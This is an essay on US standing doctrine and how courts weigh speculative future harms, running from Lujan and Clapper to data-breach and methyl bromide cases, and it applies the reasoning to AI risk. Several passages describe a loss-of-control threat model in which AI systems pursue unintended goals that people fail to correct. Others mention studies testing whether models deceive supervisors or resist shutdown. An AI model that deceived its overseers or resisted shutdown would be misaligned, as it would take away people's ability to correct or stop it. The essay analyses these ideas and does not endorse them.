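# How Courts Treat Speculative and Certainly Impending Future Harms, and What This Means for AI Risk

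## How law treats harm that has not happened yet

Most lawsuits concern harm that has already happened, as when a driver hits a pedestrian and a court decides who pays. Courts and regulators also deal with harm that may come later. A worker who has breathed asbestos may ask for money because cancer has become more likely. A landowner may ask a judge to stop a factory before it pollutes a river, and a government agency may keep a drug off the market before any patient has taken it. In each case, the court or agency has to decide whether the danger is likely enough, and supported by enough evidence, to justify acting now.

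In the United States, no single test determines how the law treats harm that has not happened yet. Courts can ask four separate questions about a future harm, and a claim can pass one and fail another.

| Question | Who decides | When | Who carries the burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| May this person sue? | The judge | At the outset, and again at each later stage | The person suing |
| Does the law count risk as an injury? | The judge on what the law allows, the jury on the facts and the amount | From the first motion to dismiss until the verdict | The person suing |
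| May the jury hear the expert evidence? | The judge | When the other side objects, usually before trial | The side that offers the expert |
| May a regulator act? | The agency, subject to review by a court | Before or after a product goes on sale | Whoever the statute names |

### From the courthouse door to the regulator

Federal judges settle standing first, because without a proper plaintiff they have no power to rule on anything else. The Constitution confines them to "Cases" and "Controversies", and the U.S. Supreme Court, in *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), drew three requirements from those words. The plaintiff needs an injury in fact, meaning a concrete harm to her personally that has happened or is imminent. The defendant's conduct must have caused it. And the order she wants must be likely to prevent or repair it, which lawyers call redressability. (State courts set their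 own rules on who may sue.)

The plaintiff's burden grows as the case proceeds. General allegations may be enough in the complaint. If the defendant asks for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, the plaintiff has to produce sworn statements of specific facts, and at trial she has to prove any that the defendant disputes. The environmental groups in *Lujan* failed at summary judgment. They believed that American-funded projects abroad threatened endangered species, and two of their members swore that they meant to return to Egypt and Sri Lanka and hoped to see the animals there. When asked for a date, one of them said she did not know. The Supreme Court assumed for the sake of argument that the projects threatened the animals, but still found that the two women had not shown imminent injury to themselves.

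The U.S. Supreme Court's cases differ on how close a threatened injury must be. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), the Court applied the strict formula, which requires the injury to be "certainly impending". A looser formula accepts a "substantial risk" of injury.

Whether someone can sue over a future harm also depends on the remedy they seek. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other serious criminals. During the seven months at issue, it sent the alert to outside businesses for only 1,853 of them. The other 6,332 argued that the agency might send out their alerts at any moment. The majority answered that such a risk can support an injunction, which is an order to stop or change conduct, if it is imminent and substantial enough, but that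 it cannot by itself support a claim for money. The majority gave the example of a woman who drives home a quarter of a mile ahead of a reckless driver. If he never hits her, she has nothing to sue for. The Court left open whether someone who knows of a risk could sue over the distress it causes.

A plaintiff with standing still needs a rule of law that makes defendants liable for risk, and these rules vary by jurisdiction. Michael Buckley, a railway pipefitter, breathed asbestos dust for about an hour each working day over three years. Although his employer admitted negligence, the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Metro-North Commuter Railroad Co. v. Buckley* (1997) that he could recover neither damages for his fear of cancer nor a lump sum for future checkups, because he had no symptoms.

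An Illinois jury gave Diane Dillon $500,000 for the increased risk of future harm from a catheter fragment that had lodged in her heart, where removing it was too dangerous. Her risk of infection was between 0 and 20% and her other risks were 5% or less, according to the legal publisher Quimbee's case summary, *Dillon v. Evanston Hospital*. The Illinois Supreme Court's *Dillon v. Evanston Hospital* (2002) ordered a new trial on the amount of that award but upheld the rest of the judgment in her favor. Unlike Buckley, she already had a physical injury to which she could attach the risk. The same court later rejected a claim by Chicago residents who wanted the city to pay for medical tests after it had replaced water mains and meters in their area. The judges held that an increased risk without a present physical injury does not entitle anyone to the cost of monitoring, as the Federalist Society's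 *State Court Docket Watch* (2020) reports.

Risk claims depend heavily on expert testimony, which the judge may exclude before a jury hears it. *The Admissibility of Expert Testimony* (2025), a National Academies chapter in the science manual for American judges, explains the test in Rule 702, the federal rule on expert testimony. The judge admits a disputed opinion only after finding it more likely than not that the expert's methods are reliable and that she has applied them reliably to the facts. If the judge excludes the only expert on causation, the case can end before trial.

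A regulator can act without an injured plaintiff. The legislature decides what sort of danger an agency may act on and who bears the burden of proof, which can be the company rather than the people at risk. For example, a manufacturer must show the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug is safe and effective before the agency will approve it, and the agency can add conditions, such as special training for prescribers or use only in hospitals. The European Union's treaties base environmental policy partly on the precautionary principle, which allows authorities to act against a serious risk before science has fully established it.

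The U.S. Supreme Court's *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024) shows how much a regulator's position can differ from a plaintiff's. The FDA approved the abortion drug mifepristone in 2000 under tight restrictions, which it relaxed in 2016 and 2021. Four medical associations and several doctors sued. A federal judge in Texas found that they would suffer irreparable harm and in effect ordered the drug off the market. The Supreme Court did not decide whether the FDA had acted lawfully, because the plaintiffs had no personal stake in the dispute. They neither used nor prescribed the drug, the agency required nothing of them, and wanting to make a drug less available to other people is not enough. Plaintiffs who object to the regulation, or lack of regulation, of someone else usually have this difficulty, because they must show that the third party will react in predictable ways that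 then injure them.

### A small risk can be well proved

In civil cases, plaintiffs ordinarily must prove the facts they assert by a preponderance of the evidence, which means showing that they are more likely than not true. A probability of future harm can be one of those facts, so the harm itself need not be more than 50% likely. Suppose a woman claims that a chemical spill has given her a 2% chance of a certain cancer. She has to persuade the jury, to more than 50% confidence, that her risk really is 2%, but she does not have to show that she will probably fall ill. If the jurors think there is only a one-in-three chance that her expert's figure is sound, she loses, whether that figure is 2% or 90%.

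In *Anderson v. Golden*, a medical negligence case, an Illinois appeals court distinguished a future injury from an increased risk of one. The trial judge had barred testimony about future complications unless they were reasonably certain to occur. The appeals court reversed, holding that a patient may offer evidence, to a reasonable degree of certainty, that negligence has increased her risk of a complication, even if the complication is less than 50% likely. The jury decides how much to award for the increased risk.

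In *Dillon*, the Illinois Supreme Court pointed to a model jury instruction from Connecticut that gives one way to value the risk. The jury works out what the plaintiff would receive if the harm were certain, then multiplies that sum by the "proven probability" that it will occur. If the cancer would justify $1 million in damages, a proven risk of 2% is worth $20,000. *Tom Demetrio Discusses Illinois Supreme Court Ruling*, an article on the website of Dillon's law firm, Corboy & Demetrio, reproduces the instruction.

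Courts can also write a probability threshold into the rule. California's highest court did so in *Potter v. Firestone Tire & Rubber Co.* (1993), where it ruled that plaintiffs in negligence cases cannot recover damages for fear of cancer unless they are more likely than not to develop it. Under such a rule, the woman with the 2% risk loses no matter how good her evidence is. An opponent who calls a claim about a remote catastrophe "too speculative" may therefore mean either that the probability is too low for the rule or that nobody has shown what the probability is.

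### Counting, modelling and arguing

How hard it is to prove a risk of future harm depends a good deal on how the risk is estimated. Cancer rates come from counting past cases, so the Supreme Court in *Buckley* could cite the share of Americans dying in 1994 who died of cancer (23.5%) without any theory of how tumours form. Applying such rates to one person takes more work. Buckley had smoked up to a pack a day for 15 years. After allowing for that, one of his experts put his added risk of death from asbestos-related disease at 1% to 5%, and the other put it at 1% to 3%. Still, both experts had records of earlier workers to start from.

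Climate damage in 2080 cannot be observed yet, so scientists project temperatures from physical laws and assumptions about future emissions, and economists then estimate what those temperatures would cost. They can check parts of this chain against past records, but not the final cost estimates. Efforts to bring modelled risk into court have met political resistance. The judges' science manual gained its first chapter on climate science in December 2025. Within weeks 27 Republican state attorneys general called it "advocacy-based" and asked for its removal, and in February the Federal Judicial Center, which publishes the manual with the National Academies, took it out, as the magazine Eos reported in *Climate Science Has No Place in Scientific Reference Manual for Judges* (2026). The Academies kept the chapter online until August, then withdrew it after criticism from President Trump that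 Scientific American describes in *National Academy of Sciences pulls climate chapter from judges' manual* (2026). They cited a review of how the chapter came about and said the validity of climate science was not in question. The episode is evidence that the subject has become contested, but it reveals little about the quality of the models.

An argument-derived risk is based on neither a count of past cases nor a tested model. The main example here is loss of control of advanced AI, in which people can no longer correct or stop systems that act against their interests. A typical estimate breaks the danger into four steps: developers build systems that outperform people at most important tasks, some of those systems pursue goals that nobody intended, people fail to notice or correct this in time, and the result is catastrophic. The estimator gives each step a probability, assuming the earlier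 steps have occurred, and multiplies the four together. With invented figures of 80%, 50%, 50% and 20%, the answer is 4%. Someone who agrees about the first and last steps but puts the middle two at 10% each gets 0.16%, which is 25 times lower. There is no record of past cases to show which estimate is closer to the truth.

Some of the evidence on the two middle steps comes from observation. Researchers give existing models staged tasks and record whether they deceive their supervisors or resist shutdown. Argument is again needed to judge how far the results apply to systems that nobody has built yet.

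People disagree sharply about how much weight warnings of existential risk from AI deserve. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, written for the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, argues that company executives talk about the end of civilisation to draw attention away from documented harms such as discrimination and deepfakes. He points out that the executives who called for a moratorium on new language models in March 2023 did not observe one themselves. On the other side, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a public statement in May 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, leading computer scientists who do not run AI companies, also signed it, and a commercial motive does not explain their signatures well.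 Kayser-Bril writes about motives and does not examine the steps of the argument for existential risk, which could be correct even if it serves the people who make it. The signatures show that serious people are worried, but they do not provide a probability that a court could use.

### What judges fear from loose and strict tests

In *Buckley*, the majority explained why judges hesitate to award damages for risk. Contact with carcinogens is common, and the majority cited an estimate that 21 million Americans had been exposed to asbestos at work. It worried that if each could sue while healthy, companies would face unpredictable and unlimited liability, and courts would have little basis for separating serious claims from trivial ones. Money might also run out before people who became ill could claim it. The plaintiff wanted $34,200 for checkups ($950 a year for 36 years), whereas people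 already injured by asbestos were settling with a group of manufacturers for about $12,500 on average. The majority admitted that it was raising some of these questions without having the answers, so its concerns are better read as reasons for caution than as findings about what would happen.

The other worry is that courts will take too much power from elected officials. In the mifepristone case, the Supreme Court wrote that a federal court is "not a legislative assembly, a town square, or a faculty lounge", and that 330 million citizens cannot each bring it their objections to government policy. Under strict standing rules, judges decide some disputes late and others never. The Court considers this a merit because elected officials can weigh interests that no party to a lawsuit represents.

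A strict approach also has drawbacks. Buckley argued that early checkups catch disease while doctors can still treat it, and that a careless employer should pay for them, not the worker it exposed. The majority called such considerations important, and two justices would have let him seek the money for monitoring. The reasoning in *TransUnion* also assumes that either the harm occurs and the victim sues, or it does not and she has lost nothing. That works for car crashes but less well for a disease that takes thirty years to appear, by which time the company may be bankrupt. It does not work at all for human extinction, because no plaintiff, defendant or court would remain. Damages would be useless, and an injunction would have to come beforehand. Yet a plaintiff who asks for one must show that the injury is imminent, and an irreversible danger may not look imminent until it is too late to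 stop.

The usual reply is that legislatures and agencies can act earlier than courts. This is a good reply for drugs, because Congress requires manufacturers to prove a drug is safe before they sell it. It is much less convincing when no agency has the power to address the danger.

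## Clapper v. Amnesty International and the "certainly impending" test

In 2008, Congress widened the government's power to monitor foreigners' communications by adding Section 702 to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. The same day, a group of American lawyers, journalists, human rights workers and organizations asked a federal court to strike the new law down. Under the older law, officials who wanted to monitor calls and emails between the United States and abroad had to identify each target to a special intelligence court and show probable cause to believe that the target was a foreign power or its agent. Section 702 dropped both requirements for foreigners outside the country. Once the intelligence court had approved general procedures for choosing targets and protecting Americans' privacy, officials could authorize surveillance for up to a year. They could not target Americans,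 but they might still record an American who telephoned a foreign target.

The plaintiffs expected the government to intercept their calls and emails. Scott McKay represented a man acquitted of terrorism charges in 2004, and he swore that the government had intercepted some 10,000 of the man's phone calls and 20,000 of his emails under the older law. Sylvia Royce represented a Guantánamo prisoner and took calls from his brother, a student in Germany. Joanne Mariner, a human rights researcher, tried to trace people whom the CIA had sent to countries that tortured them, so she regularly phoned former detainees and their relatives. To protect such conversations, some plaintiffs avoided certain calls and emails or spoke only in generalities. They also said they would have to travel abroad to talk in person.

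The trial judge found that the plaintiffs lacked standing. The appeals court in New York disagreed, because it saw an "objectively reasonable likelihood" that the government would intercept their communications at some point. In February 2013 the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision, five to four. Justice Samuel Alito wrote for the majority that a reasonable likelihood was not enough, because a threatened injury must be "certainly impending".

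### Five steps from the law to the injury

The majority listed five things that had to happen before Section 702 could injure the plaintiffs:

1. The government would have to target the foreigners they talked to. The plaintiffs did not know whom it was targeting, and the law permitted surveillance without requiring any.
2. It would have to use Section 702 and not some other method, such as the older surveillance rules or information from a foreign intelligence service.
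3. The judges of the intelligence court would have to approve the government's procedures.
4. The government would have to succeed in capturing the foreigners' communications.
5. The plaintiffs would have to be taking part in the particular communications it captured.

Step 2 also meant that even if the plaintiffs could prove that someone was about to record their calls, they would still have to show that Section 702 was the cause.

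The case had reached summary judgment, so the plaintiffs needed specific facts, but they had mostly offered beliefs. Christopher Hedges, a journalist, stated that he had "no choice but to assume" that the government might be monitoring his international communications. At oral argument, someone suggested that officials could tell the judge in private whether they were intercepting the plaintiffs' communications. The majority rejected this, partly because plaintiffs have to prove their own standing and partly because a terrorist could then file a lawsuit to find out whether he was under surveillance.

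This left the plaintiffs needing evidence that only the government had. They argued that if they could not sue, nobody could. The majority replied that this was untrue, and that it would not be a reason to find standing even if it were true. Prosecutors must notify a defendant before using evidence from Section 702 surveillance, and the defendant can then challenge the surveillance. A communications company that is ordered to help can also challenge the order.

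### Spending money out of fear

The plaintiffs also argued that they were already injured because they were spending time and money on precautions, whether or not anyone was listening. The majority answered that people "cannot manufacture standing" by spending money to avoid a harm that is not certainly impending. Otherwise, a plaintiff could gain standing by buying a plane ticket out of any fear that was not paranoid. The majority also doubted that the plaintiffs took these precautions because of Section 702. McKay had similar reasons to be careful under the older law, and the only specific trip in the record was a lawyer's visit to New York City to meet other lawyers.

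Three years earlier, in *Monsanto Co. v. Geertson Seed Farms* (2010), the Court had accepted precautionary costs as an injury. Conventional alfalfa farmers feared that bees would carry pollen from genetically engineered alfalfa to their crops, and they would have to pay for testing even if no contamination occurred. The *Clapper* majority distinguished the case by pointing to evidence that growers were already planting engineered alfalfa in all the major seed-producing areas, and that the farms lay well within the bees' range of at least two to ten miles. On this view, the cost of a precaution counts as an injury only after the plaintiff has proved the danger.

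### Footnote 5, the dissent and Driehaus

The majority also cited *Monsanto* in footnote 5, which softens the strict rule. It conceded that the Court's cases "do not uniformly require" literal certainty and that the Court had sometimes accepted a "substantial risk" of harm. It added that the plaintiffs failed this looser test too, "to the extent that" the test is relevant and differs from the strict one. The majority did not explain in the footnote how large a substantial risk must be or when a plaintiff may rely on one.

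Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for the four dissenters, thought interception was as likely as most things people predict from common sense. The plaintiffs discussed terrorism suspects with people abroad. The government had a strong motive to listen, had listened to such conversations before, and had the technology to continue. The intelligence court was also unlikely to block it. Of 1,676 applications in 2011, the government withdrew two and the court approved the rest, modifying 30. Breyer wrote that one can always imagine an exception, such as a special chemical that keeps the streets dry in pouring rain, but that the side relying on the exception should have to show it exists.

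Justice Breyer, dissenting, also argued that courts routinely act on uncertain predictions. If homeowners claimed that unlawful dam-building would probably flood their houses, he suggested, a court would not turn them away because the risk was only 60% and not 90%. He read some earlier cases as using "certainly impending" to describe a danger that was sufficient but not necessary for standing. In others, he thought the phrase concerned when an injury would occur, not whether it would. He would have required a "reasonable probability" or "high probability" of harm. He might also have mentioned *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), in which the Court let a state sue over climate change.

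The looser test reappeared the next year in the Supreme Court's *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014). An anti-abortion group had planned a billboard accusing Ohio congressman Steve Driehaus of voting for "taxpayer-funded abortion" because he had supported President Obama's health care law. Ohio made it a crime to tell certain deliberate or reckless lies about candidates, and Driehaus complained to the state elections commission. A panel voted two to one that the group had probably broken the law. Four days later, the group sued to overturn the statute. Driehaus lost the election and withdrew his complaint, but the group kept suing because it wanted to make similar statements in future campaigns. The appeals court considered the prospect of another complaint speculative, partly because Driehaus had left for Africa with the Peace Corps.

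All nine justices disagreed with the appeals court. They wrote that a future injury "may suffice" if either it is "certainly impending" or there is a "substantial risk" of it. They found the threat substantial because the group had already faced a complaint over the same kind of statement, anyone with knowledge of an alleged lie could file another, and the commission handled about 20 to 80 such complaints a year.

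SCOTUSblog's *Susan B. Anthony List, Clapper footnote 5* (2014), a commentary by the law professor Marty Lederman, concludes that the substantial-risk test in footnote 5 now generally governs. Any injury that is certainly impending also poses a substantial risk, so a plaintiff only has to pass the easier test. Lederman thought a criminal prosecution of the group almost unthinkable, so the result is hard to explain under the stricter test. But the Court said only that an allegation of substantial risk "may suffice", and it limited its conclusion to "the circumstances of this case", which involved political speech and a criminal penalty. A later court could therefore demand more from a plaintiff in another field.

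### What five steps do to a probability

If each of five steps is 80% likely, the chance that all of them happen is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. At 90% each, it is about 59%. For the whole chain to be more likely than not, each step has to be at least about 87% likely.

These results are correct only if each figure is the probability of a step given that the earlier steps have already happened. If someone puts step 4 at 50% partly because the government may never target the plaintiffs' contacts, she counts the doubt about step 1 twice, and her result will be too low.

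The calculation also describes a single communication, whereas the plaintiffs made many and needed the government to intercept only one. If 100 calls each had an independent 1% chance of interception, the chance of at least one interception would be about 63%. Real calls are not independent, since the same targeting decisions and court approval affect many of them. Still, Breyer predicted only that the government would intercept "at least some" of the plaintiffs' communications, which is much more likely than the interception of any particular call.

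The majority assigned no probability to any step, and parts of its opinion make little sense as a multiplication of probabilities. If the intelligence court approves nearly everything, step 3 barely lowers the overall probability. Yet the majority treated it as a separate reason for doubt, because it was reluctant to accept theories that "require guesswork as to how independent decisionmakers will exercise their judgment". It cited an earlier ruling that nobody can prove in advance what a court will decide. Step 2 was partly about causation, which no probability of interception could settle. On the other hand, steps 4 and 5 were mainly about whether the surveillance would happen to pick up the plaintiffs' conversations, and the majority did complain of a "highly attenuated chain of possibilities". The length of the chain probably hurt the plaintiffs' case, but the majority seems to have objected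 mainly to guessing what other people would choose to do.

*Driehaus* shows that a plaintiff can overcome this objection with a track record. A political opponent also chooses independently whether to file a complaint, but the Court was willing to predict that choice from past complaints. It contrasted the group's history with the *Clapper* plaintiffs' failure to show that anyone had monitored them under Section 702.

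A risk derived from an argument has no such track record. The earlier four-step estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe came to 4% on one set of invented figures, and its steps depend on what developers and supervisors decide to do with systems that nobody has built. A court that follows *Clapper* might reject the estimate without asking whether 4% is high enough. *Clapper* has counted against the plaintiff in *Hunt v. OpenAI*, a lawsuit over the future dangers of AI.

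### Reading "substantial risk" as expected value

Under every test so far, courts consider how likely the harm is and take little account of how bad it would be. In *Standing Uncertainty* (2015), Andrew Sand, then a law student, proposed that courts read "substantial risk" as expected value, which is the size of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, with the results added together. In his example, a 20% chance that illegal surveillance will cost someone $10,000 is an expected loss of $2,000. He found support in a 2014 opinion by the appeals judge Richard Posner, who accepted that a 10% chance of $1,000 is worth $100 and "is real even though not certain".

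Sand proposed this test only for people who are already suffering because of a fear, such as a lawyer who pays for flights to avoid the telephone. He accepted that likelihood alone could decide a claim about an injury that has not happened yet. But he argued that these people's losses already exist and have a size, which the majority's test leaves out. *Monsanto* fits his proposal fairly well, because the Court considered both the farmers' costs and the risk of contamination.

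The wording of *Clapper* weighs against Sand. Footnote 5 concerns a substantial risk "that the harm will occur" and does not mention how large the harm is. Sand also cites the footnote to show that the two tests are distinct, but there he omits the words "to the extent that", which leave the matter open. The "or" in *Driehaus* helps him show that there are two tests, but not that either measures the size of the harm. He is also unclear about which loss a court should multiply. His argument depends on the money plaintiffs have already spent, but his worked example uses the future cost of the surveillance.

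A more basic objection is that an expected value is only as reliable as the probability used to calculate it. Suppose a plaintiff fears that AI will kill her, and a court values her life at $10 million. If the risk is 4%, her expected loss is $400,000. If it is 0.16%, the more skeptical estimate from the earlier example, her expected loss is $16,000. Both are far more than the $2,000 in Sand's example, so it would hardly matter to her standing which estimate the court used. The court would still have to decide whether there was enough evidence for either estimate, and the *Clapper* plaintiffs lost for lack of evidence. If the court skipped that question, almost anyone could sue by naming a large enough disaster.

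### TransUnion and stolen data

The *Clapper* plaintiffs wanted a declaration and an injunction. Suing for damages over a risk has been harder since *TransUnion*, a credit-report case that the U.S. Supreme Court decided 5–4. The majority let the 1,853 class members whose alerts had gone to outside businesses seek damages over their inaccurate files, but not the rest. Class Defense Blog's *Supreme Court Adopts Robust View of Article III Standing Limitations in TransUnion* (2021) explains the difference by analogy with defamation, which courts have long let people sue over. Sending a business a report that labels someone a potential terrorist resembles defamation, but keeping the same label in an internal file does not.

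The risk that the company would send out the other alerts later did not support a claim for damages because, as Greenberg Traurig's *No Concrete Harm, No Standing* explains, standing to seek an injunction does not necessarily bring standing to seek damages. Yet the risk was not obviously remote. By actual count, the company had sent out alerts for about 23% of the class in seven months. SCOTUSblog reports that the dissenters thought the majority was overriding Congress's judgment that the company's misdeeds deserved redress.

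Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court's TransUnion Ruling Curbs Consumer Privacy Claims* (2021) reported that attorneys expected the decision to limit privacy class actions. It noted that the same standing problem can arise after a data breach, in which criminals may obtain card or Social Security numbers without using them.

The federal appeals courts, known as circuits, had already reached different results in such cases. In *Remijas v. Neiman Marcus* (2015), hackers had gained access to about 350,000 payment cards, and 9,200 of them had fraudulent charges. The Seventh Circuit also allowed customers whose cards had not been misused to sue, reasoning that hackers who break into a store's database presumably intend to commit fraud sooner or later. Like Breyer, the judges predicted what strangers would do from their motives.

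The Fourth Circuit was less willing to do so in *Beck v. McDonald* (2017), after a laptop with information about roughly 7,400 patients disappeared from a veterans' hospital in South Carolina. A thief might have wanted only the laptop, and the patients had found no evidence of misuse. They argued that 33% of those affected would become victims of identity theft. The court replied that more than 66% would then suffer no harm, and that 33% fell far short of a substantial risk. A chain of five steps, each 80% likely given the ones before it, also has about a 33% chance of being completed.

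Some of this disagreement comes from differences in the facts. In *McMorris v. Carlos Lopez & Associates* (2021), the Second Circuit pointed out that no appeals court had ruled out standing based on a risk of identity theft. It considered whether someone had deliberately targeted the data, whether anyone had misused any of it, and how sensitive it was. The employer had accidentally emailed its staff a spreadsheet with the Social Security numbers of about 130 current and former workers. The court held that the workers lacked standing because no one had stolen the data and there was no sign of misuse.

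*TransUnion* has not ended damages claims over stolen data that no one has yet misused. In *Clemens v. ExecuPharm* (2022), a ransomware gang had posted a former employee's records on the dark web, where criminals trade stolen information. The Third Circuit held that she could seek damages because the substantial risk of identity theft had already caused her distress and made her spend time and money on precautions. This is compatible with *Clapper* as long as the court finds the risk substantial before it counts the precautions. Under this approach, a substantial risk of misuse may be enough for an injunction, but a damages claim also requires some present harm.

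A recent ruling from the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, reduces the need for plaintiffs to predict future harm. The court held that the unauthorized disclosure of sensitive health information was enough for standing (Elbert, Rozen and Kiefer, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Holds Disclosure of Health Information Can Establish Standing*). In what appears to be the same case, an associate had emailed confidential health records to the wrong members of a health plan (Santiago, 2026, *AmeriBen's emailed spreadsheet sparks Ninth Circuit health data ruling*). If disclosure is itself the injury, a plaintiff does not have to show what the recipients will do with the records. The workers in *McMorris*, whose details were also in a misdirected spreadsheet, had instead based their claim on identity theft that might follow.

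## Methyl bromide and climate change: courts that accepted small or remote risks

Seven years before *Clapper*, a federal appeals court let an environmental group sue over a risk of about 1 in 200,000. The case concerned methyl bromide, a gas that farmers inject into soil to kill pests before planting. The gas destroys ozone high in the atmosphere, so more ultraviolet light reaches the ground and more people develop skin cancer and cataracts. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, required developed countries to stop producing and importing methyl bromide by 2005, except for "critical uses" that the treaty's members approved. For 2005, the members allowed the United States 8,942 metric tons, of which 7,659 could be newly produced or imported.

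The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a rule permitting the full amount. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, objected that the country already had large stocks of the gas and should use them first. The NRDC challenged the rule in the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington that hears many cases against federal agencies.

### From 1 in 4.2 billion to 1 in 200,000

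NRDC's expert, Sasha Madronich, estimated that the new supply would cause more than 10 deaths, 2,000 nonfatal skin cancers and 700 cataracts. In March 2006, the D.C. Circuit dismissed the case, *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency*, for lack of standing. The judges divided the 10 deaths by 293 million Americans and by the 145 years that the model covered, which gave each person a 1 in 4.2 billion chance of dying from the new supply in a given year. They called this risk minuscule. An expert for the methyl bromide industry said that even if NRDC's members were immortal, about 12,000 years would pass before one of them died because of the rule.

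The judges had chosen the rarest of the three harms and a short period. They dealt with nonfatal skin cancer only in a footnote, where they put the risk at 1 in 21 million "over the next 145 years". That was a mistake, because they had already divided by 145 and the figure was the risk for a single year. Over the whole period, 2,000 cases among 293 million people is a risk of about 1 in 146,500.

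NRDC asked the judges to reconsider. The EPA's expert, who had built the model both sides relied on, told the court that lifetime risk was a more appropriate measure than annual risk. The EPA put the lifetime risk of nonfatal skin cancer from the rule at 1 in 129,000, and the industry's expert put it at 1 in 200,000. In August, the same three D.C. Circuit judges withdrew their opinion and held that NRDC had standing after all.

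Even the industry's figure is about 21,000 times the risk the judges had first considered. Counting nonfatal cancers instead of deaths accounts for a factor of 200, and measuring the risk over a lifetime instead of a year accounts for roughly another factor of 100. So the case depended mostly on how the judges expressed the risk, and hardly at all on new evidence about the gas.

In their first opinion, the judges had also doubted the model. It assumed that exemptions would continue until 2018, although nothing showed that the EPA planned any after 2006, and it may have counted cases outside the United States. The judges did not raise these doubts again in the second opinion. By then both of NRDC's opponents had supplied their own figures, and the judges thought even the lower one was enough.

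Causation was also easier to show than in *Clapper*. The EPA had allowed more methyl bromide, so more would escape, thin the ozone layer and harm members' health. The court called this chain "fairly straightforward". Most of it depends on chemistry and biology, and very little on guesses about what officials will decide.

NRDC later lost the case. It had relied on decisions that the treaty's members made at their meetings, and the court held that American judges could not enforce those decisions as law.

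### Why half a million members mattered

An association can generally sue for its members if at least one of them could sue alone. NRDC had 490,274 members. Multiplying that number by each side's estimate gives the expected number of cancers among them:

- Industry's estimate: 490,274 × 1/200,000 ≈ 2.5
- The EPA's estimate: 490,274 × 1/129,000 ≈ 3.8

The judges inferred that two to four members would develop cancer because of the rule. If the members' risks are independent, the chance that at least one of them will is between 91% and 98%, even though each member's own chance is less than 0.001%. A large membership therefore makes it very likely that the rule will injure someone in the group, though nobody can predict who.

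It is debatable whether this should count. If the law requires one member who faces a serious enough risk, the other 490,273 members are irrelevant, but they are decisive if it is enough that the lawsuit would probably spare some member an injury. The D.C. Circuit did not choose between these views. It called the individual risk "sufficient" and gave the estimate of two to four cancers in the next sentence. It also declined to say whether courts should use a numerical test.

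The Supreme Court took the first view in *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009), a dispute over logging in national forests. The majority required an association to identify at least one member whom the government's conduct had harmed or would harm, and it refused to infer from the group's size that such a member existed. An association that relies on the methyl bromide case today would have to name a member and argue that a 1 in 200,000 risk to that member is enough for standing.

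The multiplication also works only for harms that affect people independently. Suppose there is a 4% chance that AI will kill everyone. A group of 490,274 people would have about 19,600 expected deaths, but the chance that at least one of them dies would still be 4%, because they would all die in the same event. A large membership would therefore not make the injury more certain. However, 4% is 8,000 times the risk that the D.C. Circuit accepted, and even the skeptical estimate of 0.16% from the earlier example is 320 times as large. A plaintiff who feared AI could use the methyl bromide case to argue that her risk is big enough, but she would still have to prove the figure.

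### Tire pressure and two "substantial" requirements

The D.C. Circuit was less receptive the following year. After a series of deaths from tire blowouts, Congress required new cars to have a warning light for underinflated tires. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration let carmakers have the light come on up to 20 minutes after a tire fell 25% below the recommended pressure. Public Citizen, a consumer group with 130,000 members, thought the law required a stricter rule, which it said would prevent injuries to several hundred people a year.

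Judge Brett Kavanaugh, who later wrote the Supreme Court's opinion in *TransUnion*, wrote the main opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Public Citizen, Inc. v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2007). He wrote that it did Public Citizen "no good to string together 130,000 remote and speculative claims". He also refused to treat the increased risk itself as an injury, because any possible future harm would then become a present one. If increased risk were enough, almost anyone could sue over almost any regulation, since almost every regulation leaves people slightly less safe than some alternative would. Judge Raymond Randolph, who had written both methyl bromide opinions, joined him.

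Kavanaugh wrote that he would have dismissed the case if he had only the Supreme Court's decisions to follow. But his own court had accepted increased risk in the methyl bromide case and in an earlier one about forest fires. He read those cases as requiring that the agency substantially increase the risk and that the final probability of harm also be substantial. A rule that doubles a risk from 1 to 2 in 100 billion fails the second requirement, while one that raises a risk from 30% to 30.001% probably fails the first.

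Kavanaugh set no numerical threshold, but he called for "a very strict understanding" of the word "substantial". This is hard to reconcile with the methyl bromide case, because few people would call a probability of 1 in 200,000 substantial. One possible explanation is that judges are more willing to accept claims based on increased risk in environmental cases. Kavanaugh quoted an earlier opinion to that effect, and Sturkie and Logan (2011), who studied four of the court's decisions from this period, also describe the court's approach as varying with the type of case.

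The judges gave Public Citizen a chance to supply figures. Its figures for the 25% threshold were larger than NRDC's and concerned deaths. The last row of this table is the product of the two rows above it.

| | NRDC (methyl bromide) | Public Citizen (tire pressure) |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Nonfatal skin cancer | Death in a crash |
| Added lifetime risk per 100,000 people | 0.5 to 0.8 | 1.2 to 8.3 |
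| Members | 490,274 | 130,000 |
| Expected cases among members | 2 to 4 | 2 to 11 |

In January 2008 the D.C. Circuit dismissed Public Citizen's case anyway. It found the calculations unreliable, so it did not decide whether such a risk would be large enough. Public Citizen's statistician had included tires that manufacturers had recalled, which usually fail because of defects rather than low pressure. He had also counted the 58% of cars in which a different threshold would have warned the driver sooner, but ignored the 39% in which the warning would have come later. To estimate the harm from the 20-minute delay, he used the share of Americans with short commutes, although they also make longer trips.

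These were real errors, and the agency and the carmakers had hired or employed people to find them. NRDC was lucky that its opponents' own numbers were enough to establish standing. Judge David Sentelle wanted to end the case in 2007. He complained that judges who debated such statistics before reaching the merits were "looking more and more like legislatures rather than courts".

### Massachusetts and its coastline

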